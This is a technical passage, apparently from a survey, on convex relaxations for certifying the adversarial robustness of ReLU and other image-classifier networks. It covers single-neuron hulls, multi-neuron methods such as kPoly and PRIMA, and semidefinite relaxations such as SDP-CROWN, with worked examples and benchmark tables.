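| MNIST 9x200, 0.015 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 307 (2,824.7 s) | 528 (3,450.7 s) | 316 | 506 | 911 |
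| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.12 | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23.1 s) | 436 (55.4 s) | 179 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig, 0.3 | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16.3 s) | 743 (24.9 s) | 771 (102.0 s) | 648 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 2/255 | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15.3 s) | 373 (38.1 s) | 398 (104.8 s) | 347 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks, and was faster on all of them. On the 9x200 network, it took about a minute per image, while the LP took 47 minutes. The exception is MNIST ConvBig, where the LP verified 743 images and FastC2V verified 691. FastC2V keeps only one of the triangle's two lower sides, so it isn't guaranteed to beat the full triangle. ConvBig is also the only network in the table trained with DiffAI, which may matter, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the network's size.

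OptC2V verified the most images of the four methods on every network, and more than twice as many as the triangle LP on 6x100. It took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the LP. It verified more images than kPoly, which relaxes several neurons jointly, on five of the seven networks. The table also includes RefineZono, which combines DeepPoly with linear and mixed-integer programs. The results for RefineZono and kPoly come from an earlier paper that used different hardware, so the table leaves out their times.

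On the 6x100 and 9x100 networks, even OptC2V verified only about half as many images as the ceiling. Some of the remaining images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the real shortfall could be smaller.

Very small weights made the linear programs for the three convolutional networks numerically unstable, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set all weights and computed bounds below 10⁻⁵ to zero for the two LP-based methods. Strictly speaking, those runs verified an approximation of each network. This rounding doesn't affect the figures for DeepPoly and FastC2V.

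### Dual solvers for graphics processors

OptC2V's running times show that general-purpose LP solvers are too slow for large networks. De Palma and colleagues wrote two specialised GPU solvers for the same relaxation. Both work with the dual problem, so they can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. But the dual has a penalty weight for each of the relaxation's exponentially many inequalities.

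The Active Set solver deals with this by keeping most dual variables at zero. It starts with the triangle's inequalities and improves their dual variables by gradient steps. At regular intervals, it finds the most violated new inequality for each neuron and starts updating that inequality's dual variable too. Finding this inequality doesn't require sorting here, because the relaxation keeps the on/off variable δ of the mixed-integer formulation, and an input belongs to I exactly when its t_i is at most δ.

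Memory use grows with every inequality that Active Set adds. The Saddle Point solver avoids this by capping the sum of the dual variables for each neuron and storing only a few running sums instead of the individual variables. Each step changes the dual variable of at most one inequality per neuron, so updating the sums takes little computation. If the cap is too low, the final bound can be looser.

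On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 5/255, Active Set produced better bounds on average than Gurobi with one new inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since Gurobi ran on a CPU, but Active Set still gave better bounds in less time when it also ran on a CPU.

De Palma and colleagues also used the solvers inside a complete verifier that splits ReLUs into cases. They tested it on 100 true robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties on which the verifier ran out of time.

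| Method | Base, 3,172 ReLUs | Wide, 6,244 ReLUs | Deep, 6,756 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, dual solver | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Gurobi, one new inequality per ReLU | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |
| Mixed-integer solver with the new inequalities | 3,228 s, 82% | 2,501 s, 64% | 3,339 s, 91% |
| ERAN toolbox | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |

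On the base network, Active Set reduced the average number of cases per property from about 68,600 to 9,500. Gurobi needed only about 1,600 cases, but took so long on each that it was slower than the triangle solver. Tightening Active Set's bounds could also take more time than it saved. In a version that used the triangle solver for easy cases, raising the number of steps from 100 to 600 cut the average time on the base network from 415 to 360 seconds, but 1,650 steps raised it to 463.

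The triangle solver in this comparison used looser bounds l and u than the barrier allows, because they came from IBP and the method of Wong and Kolter. Active Set used the same bounds, so the comparison between the two is fair, but it doesn't measure Active Set's gain over the barrier itself.

### Where the relaxation is used now

Verifiers do not seem to have adopted the hull over a neuron's inputs as a standard relaxation. *Beta-CROWN* and the α,β-CROWN verifier built on it rely on bound propagation and case splitting instead. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) also builds on an ordinary single-neuron method. To get past the barrier, it adds joint bounds for a small set of neurons, which it chooses with heuristics originally designed to decide where to split.

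Computing time may be one reason. The triangle's inequalities use all of a neuron's weights, so a verifier can evaluate them with the same fast convolutions that run the network. The new inequalities use a different subset of the weights for each neuron, so De Palma and colleagues had to write a special low-level version of the convolution, which made each step slower.

Research on the idea has remained more active in mathematical optimisation, where a trained network may be one part of a larger problem. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) derives the hull of a single neuron in networks whose neurons each output one of two values, again with a family of inequalities indexed by sets of inputs. Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, extend the hull to S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid,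 which are convex up to some point and concave after it. In one dimension, the upper boundary of such a hull is a straight line up to a "tie point" on the curve, and the curve itself after that. With n inputs, their formula either gives the boundary directly or reduces the problem to one with n − 1 inputs, so evaluating it at a point requires computing at most n one-dimensional hulls.

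## What is gained by relaxing several neurons together?

The hull over a neuron's inputs can be tighter than the triangle, but it still treats each ReLU separately. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for the same x between −1 and 1, with outputs y₁ and y₂. The difference y₁ − y₂ is always 0. But for a neuron with one input, the hull over its inputs is the triangle, which at x = 0 allows any output from 0 to 0.5. Relaxing the two neurons separately therefore allows y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the difference. Only a constraint that contains both outputs can remove this error, and multi-neuron relaxations add such constraints.

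### Two ReLUs fed by the same inputs

The DeepPoly example had two ReLUs, p = ReLU(z₁) and q = ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs between −1 and 1. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) uses the same pair, and the task is to prove that p + 2q is at most 4.

Each pre-activation can take any value from −2 to 2, but not independently of the other: z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1, and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The reachable pairs form the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box.

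At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the pre-activations are (0, 2) and the network's outputs are p = 0 and q = 2. The chord p ≤ z₁/2 + 1 allows p = 1 here, so the triangles allow the pair (p, q) = (1, 2), and p + 2q can reach 5 in the relaxation. No input produces this pair, and neither does any average of real network states. An average with p = 1 at z₁ = 0 would have to combine z₁ = −2 with z₁ = 2, and in the diamond both require z₂ = 0, while this point has z₂ = 2.

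The joint hull can be worked out by hand. For any z, 2·ReLU(z) − z equals |z|, so the diamond's inequality becomes

2p + 2q − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

At (0, 2), this inequality gives p + q ≤ 2, and since q is at least 2, p must be 0. Together with the lower sides of the two triangles, this one inequality describes the whole joint hull. The chords only limit 2p − z₁ and 2q − z₂ to 2 each, so their sum, the left-hand side of the inequality, can reach 4.

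Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the inequality also implies that p + q ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. Adding q ≤ 2 gives p + 2q ≤ 4, which is exact and proves the property. DeepPoly and the linear program with triangles both return a bound of 5.

In *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, Roth (2021) attributes the loss of tightness in separate relaxations to computing each neuron's bounds with its own worst-case perturbation. In the example, the worst case for p has x₂ = 1 and the worst case for q has x₂ = −1.

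The hull over a neuron's inputs would also give 4 here, because it implies p ≤ 1 + x₂ and q ≤ 1 − x₂. This hull works well in the first layer, where the inputs fill a box. In later layers it still assumes a box, so it captures interactions across only one affine layer at a time, as Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022) point out in *PRIMA*. A joint relaxation, by contrast, can use limits on z₁ + z₂ or z₁ − z₂ that a verifier has traced back to the network's input.

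### Computing the hull for a group of k neurons

A layer with 200 unstable ReLUs has up to 2²⁰⁰ on/off patterns, so nobody can compute its full hull this way. The k-ReLU framework of Singh and colleagues divides the layer into groups of k neurons and computes a hull for each group:

1. Sort the unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangles and put those with the largest areas together.
2. For each group, find an upper limit on every sum of its pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. For two neurons, these are the limits on ±z₁, ±z₂, ±z₁ ± z₂, which together form an octagon (the diamond is a special case).
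3. Cut this region into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each on/off pattern. Within a piece, every output is either 0 or equal to its input.
4. Compute the convex hull of all the pieces, in a space with one dimension for each input and each output.
5. Add the resulting inequalities to the linear program for the network.

The second step reduces computation, since finding the exact set of pre-activations that a group can reach would take too long. The gain in tightness also comes from this step. With only the intervals, the region would be a box, and Salman and colleagues prove that the hull would then be no tighter than separate triangles. Singh and colleagues prove that the relaxation becomes strictly tighter when the bounds on the sums exclude part of the box for at least one group.

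The work grows quickly with k:

| Neurons in the group | Limits on the inputs | On/off patterns | Dimensions of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 |

The last column matters most because the best exact algorithms need on the order of vᵏ steps in the worst case to compute the hull of v points in 2k dimensions. With 100 points, that is 10,000 steps for two neurons, 1 million for three and 100 million for four. The number of points also tends to rise with k. In the 2021 preprint of *PRIMA*, computing the exact hull of a single group of four ReLUs took several minutes.

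For groups of five, Singh and colleagues therefore compute the hulls of all ten subsets of three neurons and combine their inequalities. The resulting relaxation is looser than the true five-neuron hull but tighter than one that splits the five into separate smaller groups.

### What kPoly could certify

The verifier kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. It runs DeepPoly first and solves the linear program with joint constraints only if DeepPoly fails to prove the property. On fully connected networks, it also uses the joint constraints to tighten the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons.

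Singh and colleagues measured the effect on the bounds by passing one ball of radius 0.015 through the 9x200 MNIST network and computing the volume of the box formed by its output intervals. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so its volume shrinks much more than the individual intervals do. On a geometric average, pairs reduced the width of each interval to about a fifth, and groups of three reduced it by another 40%. This is still a large improvement, though going from two neurons to three helped much less than going from one to two.

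On this network, kPoly certified 506 images, compared with 316 for RefineZono. kPoly was also faster, taking 464 seconds per image while RefineZono took 860, but DeepPoly took less than a second.

Joint hulls don't account for all of the extra 190 images. kPoly starts from DeepPoly's bounds and RefineZono from DeepZ's, and kPoly also uses exact mixed-integer constraints to tighten the bounds for the second ReLU layer. A cleaner test compared kPoly with a version of itself that used only separate triangles. On the first 100 images for a small convolutional MNIST network, kPoly certified 35 with joint constraints and 20 with triangles alone. Choosing the groups at random instead of by area gave 34, so the choice of groups hardly mattered for this network.

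The gains were smaller on networks trained to be robust. On a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 neurons, trained with Wong and Kolter's method, kPoly certified 245 of the 290 correctly classified images and DeepPoly certified 243. DeepPoly already certified most of these images, which left little room for improvement.

Even kPoly did not use joint constraints everywhere. On the two largest convolutional networks without skip connections in its evaluation, it kept separate triangles for the first three ReLU layers. On three other networks, it kept separate triangles for the first layer and chose k so that at most 500 three-neuron hulls were needed.

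### PRIMA and overlapping groups

Groups that don't overlap miss every dependency between neurons in different groups. If a layer's six unstable ReLUs form two groups of three, kPoly's constraints cover six of the fifteen possible pairs. Müller and colleagues argue that many small, overlapping groups can capture most of the dependencies in a layer. But 100 neurons can form 161,700 groups of three, so their verifier, PRIMA, limits how many neurons two groups may share. A limit of one neuron allows at most 1,650 groups.

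Even this many groups would be too slow with exact hulls, so PRIMA approximates them, in two ways. First, it adds the outputs one at a time, which keeps the early hulls in fewer dimensions. In the diamond example, PRIMA would cut the region at z₁ = 0 and begin with q alone. In the left half, |z₂| is at most 2 + z₁, so

2q − z₂ ≤ 2 + z₁.

In the right half, 2q − z₂ ≤ 2 − z₁. We then introduce p, which is 0 in the left half and z₁ in the right half. Substituting these values into the earlier joint inequality, 2p + 2q − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2, gives the inequality for each half. The first two hulls have three dimensions, and the last has four.

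Second, PRIMA uses a faster algorithm for each hull. It converts the problem into a dual form, where each inequality of the original shape becomes a corner and taking a hull becomes taking an intersection. The standard exact method adds the second shape's constraints one by one, and each addition can increase the number of corners quadratically. PRIMA adds them all at once, which is exact in up to three dimensions but may miss some corners in higher dimensions. A missed corner in the dual is a missing inequality in the original, so the computed region can be too large but never too small, and the verifier stays sound.

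The 2021 preprint compares this approximation with the exact hull on about 400 groups of three neurons, taken from one image on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. PRIMA's method was on average 200 times faster than computing the exact hull, and its regions were only a few percent larger in volume. Both kinds of region averaged about a third the size of the region from separate triangles. PRIMA's method also produced a quarter as many inequalities as the exact hull, which made the linear programs easier to solve. Total running time fell by a factor of eight, with the same number of images certified.

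The approximation took less than 50 milliseconds for a group of four neurons. But Müller and colleagues found it better to use the saved time on more groups rather than larger ones, and kept to groups of three (k = 3) in all their experiments.

The table gives the preprint's results for the first 1,000 test images, with PRIMA's average time per image. The radius is 8/255 for the ResNet and the same as in the earlier experiments for the other networks. β-CROWN, the verifier from *Beta-CROWN*, runs on GPUs and splits ReLUs into cases. The ceiling is an upper limit on how many images any sound verifier could certify.

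| Network | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 441 | 510 (159 s) | not tested | 842 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 369 | 428 (301 s) | not tested | 820 |
| MNIST 6x200 | 574 | 690 (224 s) | not tested | 901 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 506 | 624 (395 s) | not tested | 911 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 736 | 775 (11 s) | 773 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 399 | 446 (13 s) | 462 | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 459 | 483 (176 s) | 493 | 613 |
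| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 245 | 249 (64 s) | 249 | 290 |

PRIMA certified more images than kPoly on every network. On 9x200, it certified 118 more, which closed 29% of the gap between kPoly and the ceiling. PRIMA also certified more than OptC2V, the LP-based verifier built on the hull over a neuron's inputs, wherever both had results. It was slightly ahead of β-CROWN on one network, level on another and behind on two. Part of that difference comes from the solver, since PRIMA's linear programs ran on a CPU.

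In the final version of the PRIMA paper, the method certifies up to 20% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, compared with up to 14% in the preprint. The gains were up to 30% for sigmoid networks and 34% for tanh networks, for which the main alternative was DeepPoly. In the preprint, DeepPoly certified 18 of the 98 images that one tanh network classified correctly and PRIMA certified 52, but the average time rose from 0.4 to 183 seconds.

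The usefulness of the extra tightness depends on the radius. Müller and colleagues also bounded the steering angle predicted by a self-driving network with 107,032 neurons. At radius 1/255, the certified average error fell only from 10.35° with a GPU version of DeepPoly to 10.17° with PRIMA, while the time rose from 1.55 to 130 seconds. At radius 2/255, PRIMA helped more clearly, narrowing the certified range of angles from 19.63° to 16.54°.

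Using more or better groups of neurons can at best give the exact hull of each layer, and that hull was still loose on Mao and colleagues' network with the two spikes. *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, examines whether joint relaxation can ever be exact for general ReLU networks. Joint constraints can also help a verifier that splits the problem into cases, as in the complete verifier MN-BaB.

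### Faster hulls

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) introduces WraLU, a method that further reduces the computation needed for group hulls. WraLU does not compute the lower part of the hull, because the ReLU's linear pieces, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, already provide it. It builds each upper face next to a lower one, using the edges and corners where they meet. In the diamond example, the four lower faces are already known and only one upper face has to be found. When used inside PRIMA, WraLU cut the number of constraints passed to the LP solver by up to half, with comparable or better certification results.

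*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extended the approach to sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with a method called WraAct. WraLU is efficient up to about four dimensions, while WraAct handles eight within ten seconds. On a benchmark of 100 samples, WraAct certified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. It also raised the number certified by a single-neuron verifier from under 10 to over 40.

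### Joint bounds for two or three neurons

Computing hulls faster reduces the time spent on each group, but a verifier can also save time by using fewer groups. Shmuel and Katz do this in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, published in May 2026. In each round, their method picks two or three unstable neurons from a single layer and adds joint bounds for those alone. It scores each neuron by estimating how wide the network's output range would be with that neuron fixed in each of its phases, such as on and off. It then picks the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

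The method doesn't compute a hull. It fixes the coefficients of each joint inequality in advance and searches only for the best constant. For the two ReLUs in the diamond example, one such inequality is

(p − z₁/2) + (q − z₂/2) ≤ t.

The slope of ½ comes from the chord, and the separate triangles give t = 2. To improve on this, the method bounds the left-hand side separately for each on/off pattern:

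| p | q | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ |
| on | off | x₂ |
| off | on | −x₂ |
| off | off | −x₁ |

None of these can exceed 1, so t = 1 is valid in every case. The result is the joint hull's inequality divided by two. In a deep network, the left-hand side depends on earlier relaxed layers, so the method can only estimate a safe constant for each pattern, and it keeps the loosest one. Two neurons have 4 coefficient combinations to consider, three have 20 and four have 72, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

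They tested the method in Marabou, a verifier that searches through cases and normally uses DeepPoly for its bounds. They changed only the first round of bounds, before any splitting. For comparison, they built a version that adds joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons in every layer. The 344 queries concerned the robustness of six small MNIST networks, most of them with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. A query counted as solved if Marabou proved robustness or found a violation within 235 minutes.

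| Activations | Queries | DeepPoly | Two or three neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
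| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The paper's text gives DeepPoly's count for the first four networks as 156, but its results table gives 174. The overall total of 202 and the reported 40% improvement on these networks are both consistent with 174.

Joint bounds for a few neurons solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, though 65 of these came from a single network. Joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved less than half as many queries as DeepPoly, even though they should be the tightest of the three. Shmuel and Katz attribute this to running time. Larger networks have more joint inequalities, and each takes longer to compute, so the time limit can run out before the tighter bounds help.

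The version for nearly all neurons is not kPoly or PRIMA and has not yet been compared with them, so a faster implementation might have done better. Even compared with the selective method, Marabou solved many easy queries faster with DeepPoly alone.

The network with bilinear and softmax layers was an exception, because joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, seven more than the selective method. But they took an average of 6,485 seconds per query. The selective method averaged 54 seconds on the queries it solved, so with a much shorter time limit it would probably have solved more queries on this network too.

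## What do semidefinite relaxations add?

Relaxing neurons in groups requires choosing which neurons to group, and the computation grows steeply with group size. A semidefinite relaxation instead links all the neurons of a network through a single condition on a matrix. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced such a relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth.

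### Turning products into variables

The method starts from an exact description of y = ReLU(z):

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation makes y equal to either 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of them. An interval l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as the product inequality (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which is the same as x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Nothing is relaxed yet, and all the non-convexity is now in the products.

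The next step, called lifting, gives each product its own variable. Let Z stand for z², Y for y² and M for zy. The equation y(y − z) = 0 becomes Y = M, which is linear. The variables form a matrix:

| 1 | z | y |
|---|---|---|
| z | Z | M |
| y | M | Y |

If Z, M and Y are the true products, the second row is z times the first and the third row is y times the first. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank one. Matrices of rank one don't form a convex set, so the relaxation drops this requirement and only asks that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that for all numbers a, b and c,

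a² + b²Z + c²Y + 2abz + 2acy + 2bcM ≥ 0.

With true products, the left-hand side is (a + bz + cy)², which is never negative, so the relaxation keeps every state the network can reach. Each choice of a, b and c gives one linear inequality in the matrix entries, so the allowed matrices form a convex set. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function under linear constraints and a condition of this kind.

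The condition implies that the square of any combination of z and y is at most the entry that stands for that square. For 2y − z, this entry is 4Y − 4M + Z, which equals Z because Y = M. So (2y − z)² ≤ Z, and

y ≤ (z + √Z)/2.

If Z is exactly z², the right-hand side is the ReLU itself. The relaxation is loose to the extent that Z can exceed z².

For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the SDP. The interval l ≤ z ≤ u gives the SDP the constraint Z ≤ (l + u)z − lu. With l = −1 and u = 1, this becomes Z ≤ 1, and the SDP's upper bound on y is (z + 1)/2, the same as the triangle's. With l = −4 and u = 1, the SDP is looser at z = 0, where it allows y = 1 and the triangle allows at most 0.8.

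### Two ReLUs at once

The SDP does better when neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the pair from the DeepPoly example, p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The maximum of p + q is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3.

Let Z₁ and Z₂ stand for the squares of the two pre-activations. Both come from the same matrix entries, those for x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. When we add Z₁ and Z₂, the x₁x₂ terms cancel, leaving twice the entry for x₁² plus twice the entry for x₂². Neither entry can exceed 1, so Z₁ + Z₂ ≤ 4. Adding the upper limits on p and q gives

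p + q ≤ x₁ + (√Z₁ + √Z₂)/2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The separate intervals would allow Z₁ and Z₂ to be 4 at the same time, which gives the triangles' bound of 3. The joint hull of the two neurons is still better here, giving exactly 2. But a joint hull covers only a few neurons rather than all of them, as the matrix does.

The SDP relaxation's advantage over triangles can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1. Each weight is randomly −1 or 1, and the output is the sum of all the neurons. When all inputs are 0, each neuron's output can be as high as d/2 under the triangle relaxation, so the triangle bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d are equal, the ratio of the triangle bound to the SDP bound grows in proportion to √d.

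The SDP lies outside the framework behind the convex barrier because the semidefinite condition involves products of different neurons' values. Salman and colleagues point out that neither relaxation is always tighter. The triangle is tighter when a layer has only one neuron, and the SDP is tighter in examples like the one above. A verifier can combine them by adding the chord to the SDP as a constraint.

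### The first tests

Raghunathan and colleagues tested 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The table shows the share of images each method failed to certify, and the last column shows the error under a PGD attack.

| Network | Triangle LP | SDP | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hidden neurons, trained to limit its gradient | 97% | 20% | 15% |
| 500 hidden neurons, trained on the LP relaxation | 22% | 20% | 18% |
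| 3 hidden layers, trained on PGD attacks | 100% | 18% | 9% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the SDP gets past the barrier. With a single hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact values of l and u, so no method in the triangle framework could have certified more than the LP did. In the last row, the LP also used interval bounds in the deeper layers, which may explain part of its failure. The SDP also beat the LP, though only slightly, on the network trained to suit the LP.

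The SDP still depends on bounds for the hidden neurons, because these bounds keep entries such as Z small. Without them, the SDP failed on more than 90% of the images. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the LP.

### When is the relaxation exact?

An SDP gives the exact answer if its only solution has rank one, since the entries are then true products. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies when this happens for a modified attack problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the input, in Euclidean distance, that brings the network's output within a given distance of a target.

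For a single ReLU with input −1 and a target output of 1, getting the output within 0.75 of the target means raising it to 0.25, so the smallest change to the input is 1.25. The SDP gives a lower bound of about 1.15. If the output has to be within 0.4 of the target, the smallest change is 1.6 and the SDP is exact. Zhang's theorem implies that, for this input and target, the relaxation is loose only when the allowed distance is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

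Zhang proves that the SDP for one hidden layer is exact if the allowed distance is small enough and the original output is not too far from the target, with limits that depend on the weights. It is also trivially exact when the original input already meets the requirement. The SDP is usually loose for several layers. Even ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as ReLU(x), has a looser relaxation. In tests on a convolutional MNIST network, the SDP was exact in up to 100% of cases for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers.

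These results don't directly apply to certification, where the attacker only needs a rival class to outscore the correct one. Zhang treats that problem as the limit of ever larger target regions and finds that the relaxation is generally loose, though it can be nearly tight.

### The cost of the matrix

The matrix has one row for every input and every ReLU, plus one for the constant 1. For an MNIST classifier with 784 pixels and 200 ReLUs, it has about a million entries. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, describe this size as close to the limit of general-purpose solvers, whose running time can grow as n⁶ for a matrix with n rows. Doubling n then multiplies the time by 64. Memory grows as n⁴.

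Specialised solvers can handle larger networks because they never store the full matrix. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, solve the dual problem, where the semidefinite condition depends on one eigenvalue. They estimate it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much work as running the network forwards and backwards. Memory grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. On two PGD-trained convolutional networks, certified accuracy rose from 1% with the LP to 88% for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and from 6% to 40% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

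Chiu and Zhang instead write the matrix as UUᵀ, where U has n rows but at most 10 columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, and for the small classifier above the number of variables falls from almost 500,000 to about 10,000. The problem is no longer convex, but its dual still gives a valid bound. They tested this low-rank method on networks from the study by Salman and colleagues, this time with perturbations limited by Euclidean distance. On one network, LP methods certified at most 20.9% of images, α,β-CROWN certified 67.2%, and the low-rank method certified 76.2%. The PGD attack showed that at most 77.4% were robust.

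*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even specialised solvers become too slow above about ten thousand neurons. It combines the SDP with bound propagation to handle larger networks.

### Why Euclidean balls are hard for intervals

The ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every input within Euclidean distance ε of the original. An attacker can change one pixel by ε or many pixels by less, but can't change every pixel by ε at once. The smallest box around the ball allows this. For an image with n pixels, the box's corners are √n·ε from the centre, so with 784 pixels they are 28 times as far away as the edge of the ball.

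Bound propagation handles the ball exactly in its last step, when it minimises a linear expression over the inputs. The trouble comes earlier, because its lines for the ReLUs have to be valid over the whole box. Consider

f = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

on the disc of radius 1. The chords give f ≥ −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1. Minimising this over the disc gives −1.71, while the true minimum is −√2, or about −1.41.

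The constant −1 in this bound is too low. Since ReLU(x) − x/2 = |x|/2, its magnitude only has to match the maximum of (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2 on the disc, which is about 0.71. The value 1 is reached only at the corners of the box. Replacing −1 with −0.71 gives the exact minimum. With n neurons instead of two, the constant shrinks in magnitude by a factor of √n.

### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN makes this correction in every layer. Suppose backward substitution has reached the expression c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ in the outputs of a layer whose pre-activations lie in a ball of radius ε around ẑ. α-CROWN, the version of bound propagation with adjustable slopes, supplies a slope gᵢ for each neuron. SDP-CROWN keeps these slopes and computes a new constant,

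h = −½ [ λ(ε² − |ẑ|²) + (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)/λ ],

where |ẑ| is the length of ẑ and φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ and 0. The formula comes from the dual of an SDP for the layer, and every positive λ gives a valid bound. In the disc example, λ = 1 gives h = −0.75 and the best value, λ ≈ 0.71, gives h = −0.71. The verifier can find λ by gradient ascent, together with the slopes. An ordinary SDP would need about n² variables for the same layer.

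Chiu and colleagues prove that for a ball centred on zero, this is the best possible constant for the given slopes. For other balls, they have only experimental evidence. They retrained their test networks so that the networks would be robust enough for a meaningful comparison of verifiers. The retraining gave them small Lipschitz constants, which limit how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance.

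The table shows certified accuracy on 200 images for four of their nine networks. β-CROWN adds case splitting to α-CROWN. The "Lipschitz" column is a simple baseline that multiplies together the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

| Network, ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 1.5% | 36% | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
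| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% (88 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% (16 s) | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a full SDP. The Lipschitz baseline takes about a second and beats β-CROWN on every convolutional network. This shows how badly interval-based methods do here, though training for a small Lipschitz constant also favours the baseline.

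On the small MLP, SDP-CROWN had lower certified accuracy than β-CROWN and much lower certified accuracy than Chiu and Zhang's low-rank SDP, which certified 53% of images at about 18 minutes per image. That 53% is uncertain because a follow-up by Chiu and colleagues, using the same network and radius, reports an upper bound of 50.5% from attacks. The two tests may have used different images, or one of the figures may be wrong.

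### Geometric and functional loss

Regularising a network to keep its Lipschitz constant small lowers its accuracy. In the follow-up by Chiu and colleagues, a regularised MNIST network classifies 87.5% of images correctly, compared with 98.5% for an unregularised network with the same architecture. The follow-up introduces affine-image SDP-CROWN for unregularised networks.

The paper distinguishes geometric loss from functional loss. Geometric loss comes from allowing pre-activations that the network can't reach. Functional loss arises when the linear bound is looser than it needs to be over the set of pre-activations the verifier allows. α-CROWN has only geometric loss, but SDP-CROWN can have both.

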